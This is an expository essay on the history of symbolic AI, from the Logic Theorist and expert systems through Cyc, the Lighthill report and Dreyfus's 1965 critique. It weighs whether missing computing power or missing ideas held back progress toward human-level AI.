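# Computing power or missing ideas: what held back progress toward human-level artificial intelligence

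## The early forecasts and the question they left

Artificial intelligence became a named field of research in the summer of 1956, when mathematicians and computer scientists met for about eight weeks at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy, who coined the name for the occasion, proposed exploring the idea that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Within a few years, several founders of the field expected that human-level AI, a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a person can, would arrive in a few decades at most, but it did not arrive in that time.

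Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about what held back progress toward human-level artificial intelligence. Some thought that faster or larger computers would have brought the goal much nearer with the ideas of the day (a hardware bottleneck). Others thought that better ideas would have brought it much nearer on the computers of the day (a conceptual bottleneck). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that the early programs were the wrong kind of process altogether. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what those programs did and what their makers promised, which sometimes differs from what later writers have quoted.

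### Two symbolic programs

The dominant approach to AI from the 1950s to the 1980s was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols using rules that people write. Its leading figures included Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, they held that a symbolic system with enough structured facts and premises would eventually become broadly intelligent.

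Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist with their colleague J. C. Shaw. The program looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic, where the problems are about as hard as high-school geometry. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes how the program works. It receives a list of expressions that it may take as given (axioms and theorems already proved) and one further expression to prove. It can derive new expressions using four rules of inference. The rule of substitution, for example, allows it to replace every p in "(p or p) implies p" with "p or q", which yields "([p or q] or [p or q]) implies (p or q)". If the program succeeds, it prints a proof in which every line either is given or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Sometimes it gives up and prints nothing.

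The rules of logic permit far more steps than are useful for proving a given theorem. Exhaustive search, the main alternative that the Logic Theorist's makers had devised, would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes. The program used heuristics, rules of thumb that let it skip most of the possibilities. One was to work backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", then tried to prove A, which might be easier.

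Newell and colleagues gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic, in order. It proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, but a few took between 15 and 45 minutes, and the time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each extra step in the proof. The order of the theorems also mattered a great deal. With the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved a later one in a single step, in about ten seconds. It failed when the experimenters wiped those theorems, but after they put just one back, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes.

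The Logic Theorist's heuristics were specific to logic. In 1959 the same three men presented the General Problem Solver, whose heuristics were meant to work on many subjects. Their paper, published in *Computers and Automation* (1959), states every problem in terms of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are expressions and the operators are rules of inference. The program compares its current object with the goal object, picks out a difference, looks up an operator that affects differences of that sort, and applies it. If the operator can't be applied yet, the program sets a subgoal of making it applicable. They named this method means-ends analysis and illustrated it with a father who has to get his son to nursery school. The difference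 is one of distance, and a car changes distance. The car needs a battery, and a repair shop has batteries.

One of their worked examples starts from "R, and if not P then Q" and asks for "(Q or P), and R".

1. R stands on the left in the first expression and on the right in the second. A table links differences of position to the rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". The result is "(if not P then Q), and R".
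2. The left half now has an "if ... then" where the target has an "or". The program tries one rule, finds that it leads to a subgoal no easier than the one it already had, and drops it. A second rule turns "if A then B" into "not-A or B". Two negations cancel, which leaves "(P or Q), and R".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. The swapping rule applies again, and the result matches the target.

This took 16 goals and subgoals. With a different set of definitions, the same machinery proved a trigonometric identity, (tan + cot) sin cos = 1, in 33 goals and subgoals. The word "general" was partly justified, because the heuristics stayed the same when the subject changed. But people supplied everything about the subject: the objects, the operators, the table for logic and the ranking of differences by importance. The authors thought a program could work out the table for itself. They did not suggest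 that a program could find the right objects and operators for problems involving nursery schools and car batteries.

### What the founders forecast, 1957 to 1972

Simon made the best-known forecasts on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the address as their joint work. Four predictions carried a deadline of ten years:

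- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
- psychologists would express most of their theories as programs, or as "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like.

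Simon made a broader claim in the same speech, without giving a date. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in "a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) also include his warning that successful examples were "still very few", and his remark that "any large high-speed computer can be programmed to exhibit" intuition, insight and learning. He evidently thought that the machines were already good enough and that what remained was to program them. The chess prediction came true in substance in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. By then, Dreyfus had long since opened his critique with the four predictions.

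Others predicted when the field as a whole would succeed. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original wording for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, including four by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He was assuming that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for a machine that would set off an explosive development in science. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, before the century ended. By 1970 his date for that machine was 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field who taught at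 MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

These were real forecasts, and they were too early. But two of the most quoted examples of early hype are weaker evidence than they look. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and still maintained in the 1990s that the reporter had made it up. His denial alone would not settle much, but there are other reasons to doubt the article. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter for the article, said that it described demonstrations of the Stanford robot Shakey that never took place, and Muehlhauser found plain errors in it, including a reference to "Ronald Turing". The quotation is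 therefore not reliable evidence of anything Minsky believed.

The other example is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It comes from a passage about which jobs people would hold in 1980. Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as manipulating rough environments, some kinds of problem solving, and service that depends on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that it is not so clear that Simon meant human-level AI. That seems right, though the context does not rule it out. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so a worker can keep it even in a job that a machine could do better. Simon made a sweeping claim about technology, but he did not forecast a world in which people had no work left.

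Most early publications in the field gave no forecast at all, and sceptics had less reason to write one down. In the first survey of expert opinion, taken in 1972 and reported by Donald Michie in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated when computing systems would reach adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, that is, after 2022. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Still, nearly three quarters of them placed the goal beyond 1992, so not everyone in the field thought success was near. A handful of prominent founders had thought so, mostly in the decade before.

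### Faster machines or better ideas?

The question of why the founders' forecasts failed is too loose to test. It helps to ask separately what faster machines would have achieved with the ideas of the day and what better ideas would have achieved on the machines then available.

The two answers can both be "much" or both be "little", so blaming the hardware does not rule out blaming the ideas too. Let S be the speed of the machine and E the efficiency of the method, meaning how much useful work it gets out of each operation. Suppose success requires only that the product S × E reach some threshold. If researchers are short by a factor of a thousand, either a machine a thousand times faster or a method a thousand times more efficient would close the gap, and both answers are "much". If instead S and E must each reach a separate threshold, and both fall short, then improving only one is not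 enough, and both answers are "little".

Elementary logic fits the first case. Running on a slow machine, the Logic Theorist used heuristics to prove most of the theorems it was given. The logician Hao Wang then did better with a different idea, a decision procedure, which settles every problem of a given class. His program proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes and, as Dreyfus pointed out, used no heuristics. Faster computers would eventually have worked as well. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704, a large computer of the 1950s. That speed-up would cut a hundred-year search to about 18 minutes.

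In 1963, simulating a brain appeared to require both far more components and a plan for wiring them, and neither would have been useful without the other. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed that year that the brain had about ten billion neurons (the modern count is 86 billion), while simulated networks had at most a few thousand. He added that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them.

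Researchers already disagreed about whether human-level AI was held back by computing power or missing ideas. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with just a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas". In 1977, McCarthy said human-level AI would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. Both men thought ideas mattered most, though McCarthy did not claim that ideas would be enough.

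It is hard to hold ideas fixed while machines improve, because faster machines help people find better ideas. Someone who waits 45 minutes for one proof tries fewer methods in a day than someone who waits a second. Any attempt to divide the credit for progress between computing power and ideas therefore has to decide where to count the ideas that faster computers helped produce.

A third possible constraint is training data, the examples from which a learning program works out its own rules. The Logic Theorist hardly needed any, because its creators supplied its rules. Training data was very important for neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that adjust themselves to examples. According to IEEE Spectrum, neural network researchers had a theoretical framework and growing computer power by the 1990s, but for most applications there was not yet enough digital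 data. The web later supplied it, in billions of pages and photographs. A faster processor or a better algorithm would not by itself have produced that data in 1970.

### Units of compute

The older measure of computer speed is MIPS, millions of instructions per second. The JOHNNIAC, the RAND computer that ran the Logic Theorist, carried out about 15,000 operations per second, or roughly 0.015 MIPS. Later writers mostly count FLOP instead. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 4.1, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does each second. MIPS can't be converted exactly to FLOP/s because many instructions only move or compare data.

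The compute needed to run a system is also distinct from the compute needed to train it. Suppose a learning program has 1,000 adjustable numbers and does one multiplication and one addition for each number to give an answer. Each answer takes 2,000 FLOP, so a user who wants one answer per second needs a running compute of 2,000 FLOP/s. To learn, the program goes through 10,000 examples and does about six operations per number on each, two to produce an answer and four to work out the correction. Its training compute is therefore about 60 million FLOP in total. On the generous assumption that each JOHNNIAC operation completed one FLOP, the machine would have taken more than an hour to train the program and then about an eighth of a second to give each answer.

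## Why early symbolic programs stalled: search and hand-written knowledge

The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver both needed heuristics to avoid examining every possibility, and people to describe the subject in symbols. Both needs became obstacles once researchers moved from elementary logic to larger problems. Faster computers would have eased the search problem less than one might expect, and would have done very little about the programs' lack of everyday knowledge.

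### Search and the combinatorial explosion

A program that plans d steps ahead, with b choices at each step, has to consider about b^d sequences of steps. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Counting each side's turn as one move, a program that looks two moves ahead has to consider about 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions. Looking four moves ahead raises the number to about 1.5 million.

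A machine 1,000 times faster can examine 1,000 times as many positions in the same time. If each position has 35 possible moves, it can search x moves further, where 35^x = 1,000. This gives x = ln 1000 / ln 35 = 1.9, or roughly one extra move for each player. If the program could discard all but 6 of the 35 moves (pruning), the same speed-up would let it search ln 1000 / ln 6 = 3.9 moves further.

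The pruning is worth even more than the speed-up:

| Moves ahead | Positions with 35 choices | Positions with 6 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 36 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1,296 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 46,656 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 1.7 million |

A program with time to examine 1.5 million positions can search four moves ahead without pruning and almost eight with it. Reaching that depth without pruning would require a machine about 1.2 million times faster. The advantage grows with depth. For a program that can already search six moves ahead without pruning, adding pruning is equivalent to making the machine about 1.3 billion times faster.

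Programmers did find ways to prune on this scale, such as alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a chess program has found a move that keeps the material level whatever the opponent does. If it then finds that a second move lets the opponent win its queen, it can ignore the opponent's other replies to that move, because the second move is already worse than the first. It still chooses a move as good as the one a full search would have found. If it examines the best moves first, the number of positions falls from b^d to about b^(d/2), as if the number of choices per turn had dropped from 35 to its square root, about 6. But the method saves nothing if the program examines the worst moves first, so it works well only with a way to estimate which moves are promising.

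Other heuristics throw out moves that merely look bad, which saves more work but can lose the right one. In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy wrote that when chess programs of the early 1970s went wrong, they had usually failed to examine a line of play rather than misjudged a final position.

The work of searching grows exponentially with depth, even with faster machines and better pruning. With six choices per move, each further move multiplies the work by six, and a game of 40 moves a side would involve about 10^62 positions. A chess program therefore has to stop long before the end of the game and estimate who is ahead. Chess suits this approach fairly well, since even a count of the pieces helps with that estimate.

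Theorem proving fared worse. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) debated the state of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. In it, James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, described the optimism of the 1950s and early 1960s about programs that would search for proofs using general procedures from mathematical logic. By the time he wrote, the people most involved told him that the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

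The theory of computational complexity later gave a more precise reason for pessimism. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that researchers who applied the theory to planning, learning and game playing kept finding that the key problems were NP-complete or worse. No known method for an NP-complete problem stays fast on every case as the cases get larger, and most experts doubt that one exists. These results concern the worst cases, so a method can still do well on the cases that people care about, but finding such a method takes ideas about the particular problem.

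Faster computers would have let the early programs look a few steps further ahead, which helps a great deal in some problems, such as chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov chiefly by searching an enormous number of positions, although McCarthy had expected master-level chess to require recognizing "chess ideas" as well as better tree search. The same increase in speed would have changed little for problems that need long chains of steps.

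### Everyday knowledge and the frame problem

By the 1970s many researchers had turned from reasoning methods to what a program needs to know. People rely on a huge number of everyday facts that nobody bothers to state. The common-sense knowledge problem is how to give a program these facts and have it find the relevant ones.

*Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998) illustrates the problem with a children's story from the work of the AI researcher Eugene Charniak. Janet decides to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". Any four-year-old knows that "it" is the new kite, although the grammar suggests the kite mentioned last, which Jack already owns.

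A programmer could start by giving the program a "frame" for birthday parties. Frames, which Minsky promoted from 1974, are data structures that hold the usual facts about a type of object or event, in this case that guests bring presents and generally buy them in shops. But to work out what "it" means, the program also needs the fact that people don't want two of the same thing. That fact doesn't obviously belong with birthdays, kites or shops. It also isn't true in general, because people are happy to have more than one marble, cookie or dollar bill, and even this has exceptions, since a child can have too many marbles.

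According to Dreyfus, Minsky once thought that common sense consisted of about 100,000 facts. Storing that many is easy, but using them is harder because conclusions often depend on several facts together. There are about 5 billion ways to pick two facts out of 100,000 and about 170 trillion ways to pick three. Adding knowledge therefore makes search harder unless the program can go more or less directly to the relevant facts. Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that people do this without sorting through the alternatives.

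A computer 1,000 times faster could check every group of three in a collection ten times as large in the same time. But someone would still have to supply the facts, and checking more combinations would not reveal that the rule about duplicate presents fails for marbles.

The frame problem is the narrower difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, and it is unrelated to Minsky's frames. Suppose a household robot that reasons by logic knows that the lamp is on and the door is shut. It then carries a cup of tea from the kitchen to the living room. A person would assume that the lamp is still on. The robot cannot derive this from a rule that carrying an object changes the object's location, because the rule doesn't cover lamps. A programmer has to add that carrying a cup doesn't switch off lamps or open doors. With 100 kinds of action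 and 1,000 facts that might change, the programmer could need up to 100,000 such statements, because each action leaves nearly all the facts unchanged.

The obvious remedy is a general rule that everything stays as it was unless the program contains a reason to conclude otherwise. Logicians eventually found compact and precise ways to write such rules, but the programmer still has to supply the reasons. If the robot lifts only the cup, the tea moves with it but the saucer stays behind. If the robot trips, the carpet changes as well. More memory and speed would have made 100,000 statements manageable, but would not have supplied the list of what happens when a robot trips.

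Some researchers avoided both problems by working in a "microworld", an artificial setting so simple that a programmer could describe everything in it. The most famous example was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis. It answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks and carried out commands to move them. It could answer questions as complicated as whether any object on the table was larger than all the pyramids but narrower than whatever it was resting on.

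Hardware did limit SHRDLU. Lighthill reported that a large computer was only just sufficient for slow conversation, even about blocks. But the program's ideas were also hard to extend. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, relates that Winograd later described the famous dialogue as carefully scripted and said that the program had never worked reliably, even in its own blocks world. A faster computer would have sped up SHRDLU's replies about blocks without adding the knowledge it needed to discuss other subjects, such as birthdays.

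### Expert systems and Cyc

If intelligence depends on knowledge, people could try to write that knowledge down. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and former student of Simon, did this for specialised professions. His first expert system, DENDRAL, inferred the structure of chemical compounds from their formulas and from mass-spectrometer data. A later one, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections.

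Building such a system took several rounds of work:

1. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert and drafted rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this".
2. The engineer loaded the rules into a program that chained them together, and ran it on test cases.
3. When the answer was wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the mistake.
4. The engineer asked the expert what to change, and ran the tests again.

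Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a highly skilled professional. The claim had some basis in narrow fields. The best-known commercial system, XCON (also called R1), started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into manufacturing plans. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by the late 1980s and was saving an estimated $10 million a year, according to a textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes.

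But the rules needed upkeep, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If DEC's own figure is right, the systems saved nearly $700,000 for each of those staff, which was well worth the expense. Most companies could not repeat this. They had bought software to replace scarce experts, then found that they needed to hire other scarce experts to maintain it. Communications of the ACM attributes the collapse of the market in the late 1980s mainly to this maintenance problem. IEEE Spectrum instead attributes it to hardware, because expert systems ran on specialised machines that could not compete with cheap desktop computers. Both causes may have contributed, but a company that moved its rules to a cheaper machine would still have had to maintain them.

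The interviews also had limits. Dreyfus pointed out that experts are rarely aware of how they reach their conclusions, and that expertise may consist of too many special cases for an engineer to finish listing. He thought that MYCIN and DENDRAL succeeded because their subjects required no common sense. That seems a fair description of where the method worked, but it is hardly a criticism of the programs, since their designers chose narrow subjects on purpose.

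Douglas Lenat wanted to supply common sense by having people write it down by hand. His project, Cyc, began in 1983 or 1984 (accounts differ) at an American industrial research consortium. Lenat estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, he expected the system to know enough to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

According to IEEE Spectrum, by 2017 Cyc contained 1.5 million terms (facts and concepts) and 24.5 million rules relating them. A later count puts the rules at 30 million. The 2017 rule count is 245 times Minsky's old estimate of what common sense required, and averages about 2,000 new rules a day over 33 years. In 2021 IEEE Spectrum judged that Cyc was "still nowhere near achieving general intelligence". According to Communications of the ACM, one difficulty was that a single consistent body of knowledge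 may have been impossible to build. A rule that is right in one context is often wrong in another, as with the marbles.

Cyc is about the best available evidence on whether hand-written knowledge failed because computers were too slow. Over those 33 years, computers became many thousands of times faster while Lenat's team kept working on the same basic plan. If speed had been the main obstacle, Cyc should have succeeded at some point. It is only one project, and its defenders could say that it needed still more rules. But the machine was forecast to be reading for itself soon, and that forecast should not have to be extended indefinitely.

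### ALPAC and the Lighthill report

Governments had begun questioning the returns on their research funding well before Cyc. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported that no program had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to do so soon. American funding for machine translation then dried up.

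Machine translation was hard largely because it required knowledge as well as grammar. Lighthill noted that programs based on grammar had failed, and that programs handled language well only when they stored very detailed knowledge of the subject under discussion. A program translating general scientific text would need such knowledge of a great many subjects. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, called machine translation a technological failure but thought people were wrong to dismiss it as worthless. He said it had taught researchers early on that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning.

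Lighthill's own report criticised AI more broadly. He divided the field into three parts: automation for practical purposes, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he labelled "Building Robots". The label was misleading, since he also put chess programs and SHRDLU in that category. He found the results in automation and brain modelling respectable but disappointing, and thought the bridge had failed.

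He mainly argued that a general-purpose program needs a large store of knowledge, and that the number of ways to combine the items grows explosively with the size of the store, so unguided search fails however fast the computer is. Heuristics can guide the search, but people supply them from their own experience of the particular problem. He concluded that the successes came from human knowledge of narrow subjects and gave little reason to expect a general system. In chess, for example, the best programs after 25 years of work played like good English county club players, mostly because of formulas people had written for judging positions. He reported a general view among students of the field that highly general learning systems with large stores of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century.

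Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume. He agreed that exhaustive search was hopeless and said that AI researchers had known it for years. He argued that good heuristics express a deep understanding of a subject, and that working out how to write and combine them is worthwhile research whoever supplies them. He admitted that there was no solution in sight for making a program create its own. He thought that nobody could know yet whether heuristics could ever make a very large store of knowledge manageable, and that Lighthill's pessimism about this was "almost an act of faith".

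McCarthy made a similar reply. He wrote that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" ordinarily meant a device for reducing it. He thought Lighthill had missed the harder problem of how to represent knowledge of the world in a program, which researchers would have to make progress on before programs could acquire knowledge for themselves. Lighthill had also praised automatic aircraft landing as a triumph of conventional engineering. McCarthy answered that it worked because radio signals gave the plane's position and somebody had guaranteed a clear runway, and that landing on an unknown dirt strip that might have cows on it would take AI. But he conceded that some researchers had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for theorem proving, and that the inventors of general schemes such as the General Problem Solver had published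 predictions that failed because the schemes were less general than they thought.

Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans. Lighthill listed them as influences only because he had read their work. Michie also pointed to general results that Lighthill had left out, including alpha-beta pruning and theorems about when a search guided by heuristics is sure to succeed. He said AI researchers built robots to test theories of intelligence, just as engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics.

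Michie asked for a better computer, an American PDP-10. He wanted it less for its speed than to run the programs and languages that American laboratories had already written for it, which British computers could not run. Sutherland wanted one for the same reason. Hardware therefore held British researchers back mostly by cutting them off from other people's ideas.

Lighthill was right that the general methods of the day would not scale up, and his critics did not really dispute it. They disagreed with him about whether research on general methods was still worth funding. His argument gave less support to his view on funding, because it showed only that a program cannot examine every combination of facts, and a better way of organising or acquiring knowledge might make that unnecessary. None of the contributors claimed that faster machines alone would have been enough.

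### Funding and the disputed "AI winter"

The research council was not neutral when it commissioned the report. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that he believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) says the council had been worried about costs, and Communications of the ACM says the purpose of the commission was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. This background helps explain why the report was so hard on the bridge category, but it does not affect whether b^d grows exponentially.

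An introduction to a later online edition of the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. One history that Muehlhauser cites says the British government ended support for AI at all but two universities.

Historians disagree about whether there was an international "AI winter" from about 1974 to 1980, as many accounts claim. In 1973, the US Congress barred the military research agency ARPA, the main American funder of AI, from paying for work without direct military relevance. That restriction came from concern about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War, and would have affected AI whatever Lighthill had written. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

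According to figures in Communications of the ACM, the main American professional group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the depth of the AI winter. It grew much faster than the computing society it belonged to. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so the few famous laboratories that had depended on ARPA may still have faced real hardship. But the figures are evidence against the idea that the field as a whole shrank.

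The downturn of the late 1980s is much less controversial. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which government programmes failed, start-ups closed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence", and something close to that followed. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. In South Korea, however, funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

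The Strategic Computing Initiative, one of the programmes that disappointed, was a bet on hardware. ARPA (by then called DARPA) launched it in 1983 on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved, and also funded work on faster computers. Speech recognition progressed well, but the agency abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later redirected its computing research towards numerical work. The failure doesn't show that much faster machines would have been useless, because the trial lasted only four years and budget cuts interfered with it. Some of the DARPA-funded vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon also became a foundation for later self-driving cars.

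## Dreyfus's 1965 argument and the first replies

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s when his students told him that computers had made the theories of knowledge in his courses obsolete. His brother Stuart worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, which then hired Hubert as a consultant to assess Newell and Simon's research (Brey 2001, *Hubert Dreyfus*). RAND released his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965 over their objections.

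The title compares AI researchers to alchemists, who learned to distil mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus pointed out that people did eventually get gold from lead, but only after giving up alchemy for chemistry and nuclear physics. He thought AI's early successes were also real, but that more work of the same kind would not lead to general intelligence.

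### Early success and stagnation

Dreyfus reviewed research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found that the first three had quick success on easy tasks followed by years of little progress, while pattern recognition had progressed slowly from the start.

In the mid-1950s, a chess program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, according to Dreyfus, the only improvement was that machines now played poorly on a full-sized board. In October 1960, Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

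In problem solving, Wang's theorem-proving program had outdone the Logic Theorist without using heuristics, which Newell and Simon regarded as the core of human thinking. Newell admitted in 1962 that most of the problems of organising programs such as the General Problem Solver remained at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that few experts would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were not doing so in 1963.

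Translation had cost the most, with five US government agencies spending about $16 million on it in the ten years since Anthony Oettinger of Harvard built the first mechanical dictionary. By 1963 Oettinger called the outlook "grim" for anyone who still hoped for fully automatic, high-quality translation. In pattern recognition, one researcher had promised in 1957 that a machine would read a whole page at a glance in about two years. Six years later Oettinger expected reading machines to handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript, for the foreseeable future.

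Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, circulated a long and hostile draft reply subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objected that most of this evidence came from an anthology of early papers, and that Dreyfus had mistaken unfinished programs for failed ones. The chess program that lost to the child still had bugs, as its makers had said. Papert also thought a maturing field would naturally move from showpiece programs to technical problems, just as later aviation engineers did not each build a whole aeroplane, and that an outsider who counted only finished products would mistake this shift for stagnation.

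Papert also defended Simon against a charge of exaggeration. Dreyfus had written that a 1962 article by Simon announced a program for "highly creative" chess endgames and gave the impression that a computer champion was close. Papert answered that the article was about rules that people had followed by hand to find middle-game checkmates. Four months after the article appeared, Newell, Shaw and Simon described existing chess programs as mediocre in a paper that Dreyfus himself quoted.

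Dreyfus's evidence on translation was much better than his evidence on chess. Researchers had spent substantial money and many years on translation, the leading ones had themselves lost hope, and the ALPAC panel reached a similar verdict in 1966. However, Wang's program counts against Dreyfus's argument because it succeeded by a method that no person would use. A machine that works differently from people will not necessarily get worse results.

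### Three human abilities

Dreyfus traced the difficulties to three abilities that he thought people had and programs lacked.

He called one of them fringe consciousness, the ability to take account of things without attending to them. His example was a chess player whom Newell and Simon had asked to think aloud. The player first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, and only then worked through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the step-by-step analysis "counting out". He thought the arrangement of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the rook, without the player checking the pieces one by one.

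Simon thought the player had been searching unconsciously with good heuristics. Dreyfus asked why the unconscious search, if it was so fast and accurate, didn't continue until it found the best move. If it was not accurate, he saw no advantage in switching to a slow conscious version of the same process. One answer is that a quick, rough method can pick out a few moves worth examining, and a slower one can then examine them. Both methods can consist of definite steps.

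Another ability was telling the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a version of their logic program that made plans. They sorted its 12 operators into eight essential ones, which make large changes such as reducing "P or P" to "P", and four inessential ones, which make small changes such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored the small differences, then used that solution as a guide to the full problem. Dreyfus objected that the programmers had sorted the operators before the program ran. In his view, the sorting was the part that required insight, and nobody had suggested how a machine might do it.

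The remaining ability was tolerance of ambiguity, which lets people understand a phrase only as precisely as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, but it might mean "stand a mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. Both listeners understand the phrase without knowing an exact distance.

Dreyfus drew here on an early statement of the common-sense knowledge problem by the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Bar-Hillel had asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" must mean a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could work this out except by a trick that would fail on the next example. He called the idea of giving the machine a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical",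 because people know too many facts.

Dreyfus thought that recognising patterns often takes all three abilities together. Someone can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, even if no list of features fits every Cézanne and nothing else.

### Three arguments for a limit

Dreyfus accepted that these differences did not settle what machines could do. A program might still get human results by its own methods, and he saw no way to set a limit on how close clever heuristics could come. He therefore tried to show that some of the information people use could never be put into a digital computer. He argued that such a machine deals only with separate, unambiguous items, and that everyday life is not made up of such items. He gave three arguments, each about a different kind of information.

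The infinity of facts is his argument about betting on a horse race:

1. A bettor usually considers a horse's age, its jockey and its past performance. A machine with only those facts might do better than the average handicapper.
2. Other facts occasionally decide the race, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a recent quarrel between jockey and owner. Nobody can list all such facts in advance.
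3. A machine that checks every possible fact for relevance will never finish.
4. A machine that leaves some facts out will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

Picking extra facts at random would not help, because someone would first have to give the machine a list to pick from. Dreyfus conceded that in chess the difficulty was only practical, because the rules fix all the possibilities.

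Papert saw that the last step proves very little. Anyone who is not superhumanly quick and well informed will also sometimes do worse than another person, or even than a machine. For example, a human bettor who has never heard of the allergy loses money too. Papert called this the "superhuman human" fallacy because Dreyfus measured the machine against a person who overlooks nothing. To show that machines cannot match people, Dreyfus would have needed to show that machines must do worse overall.

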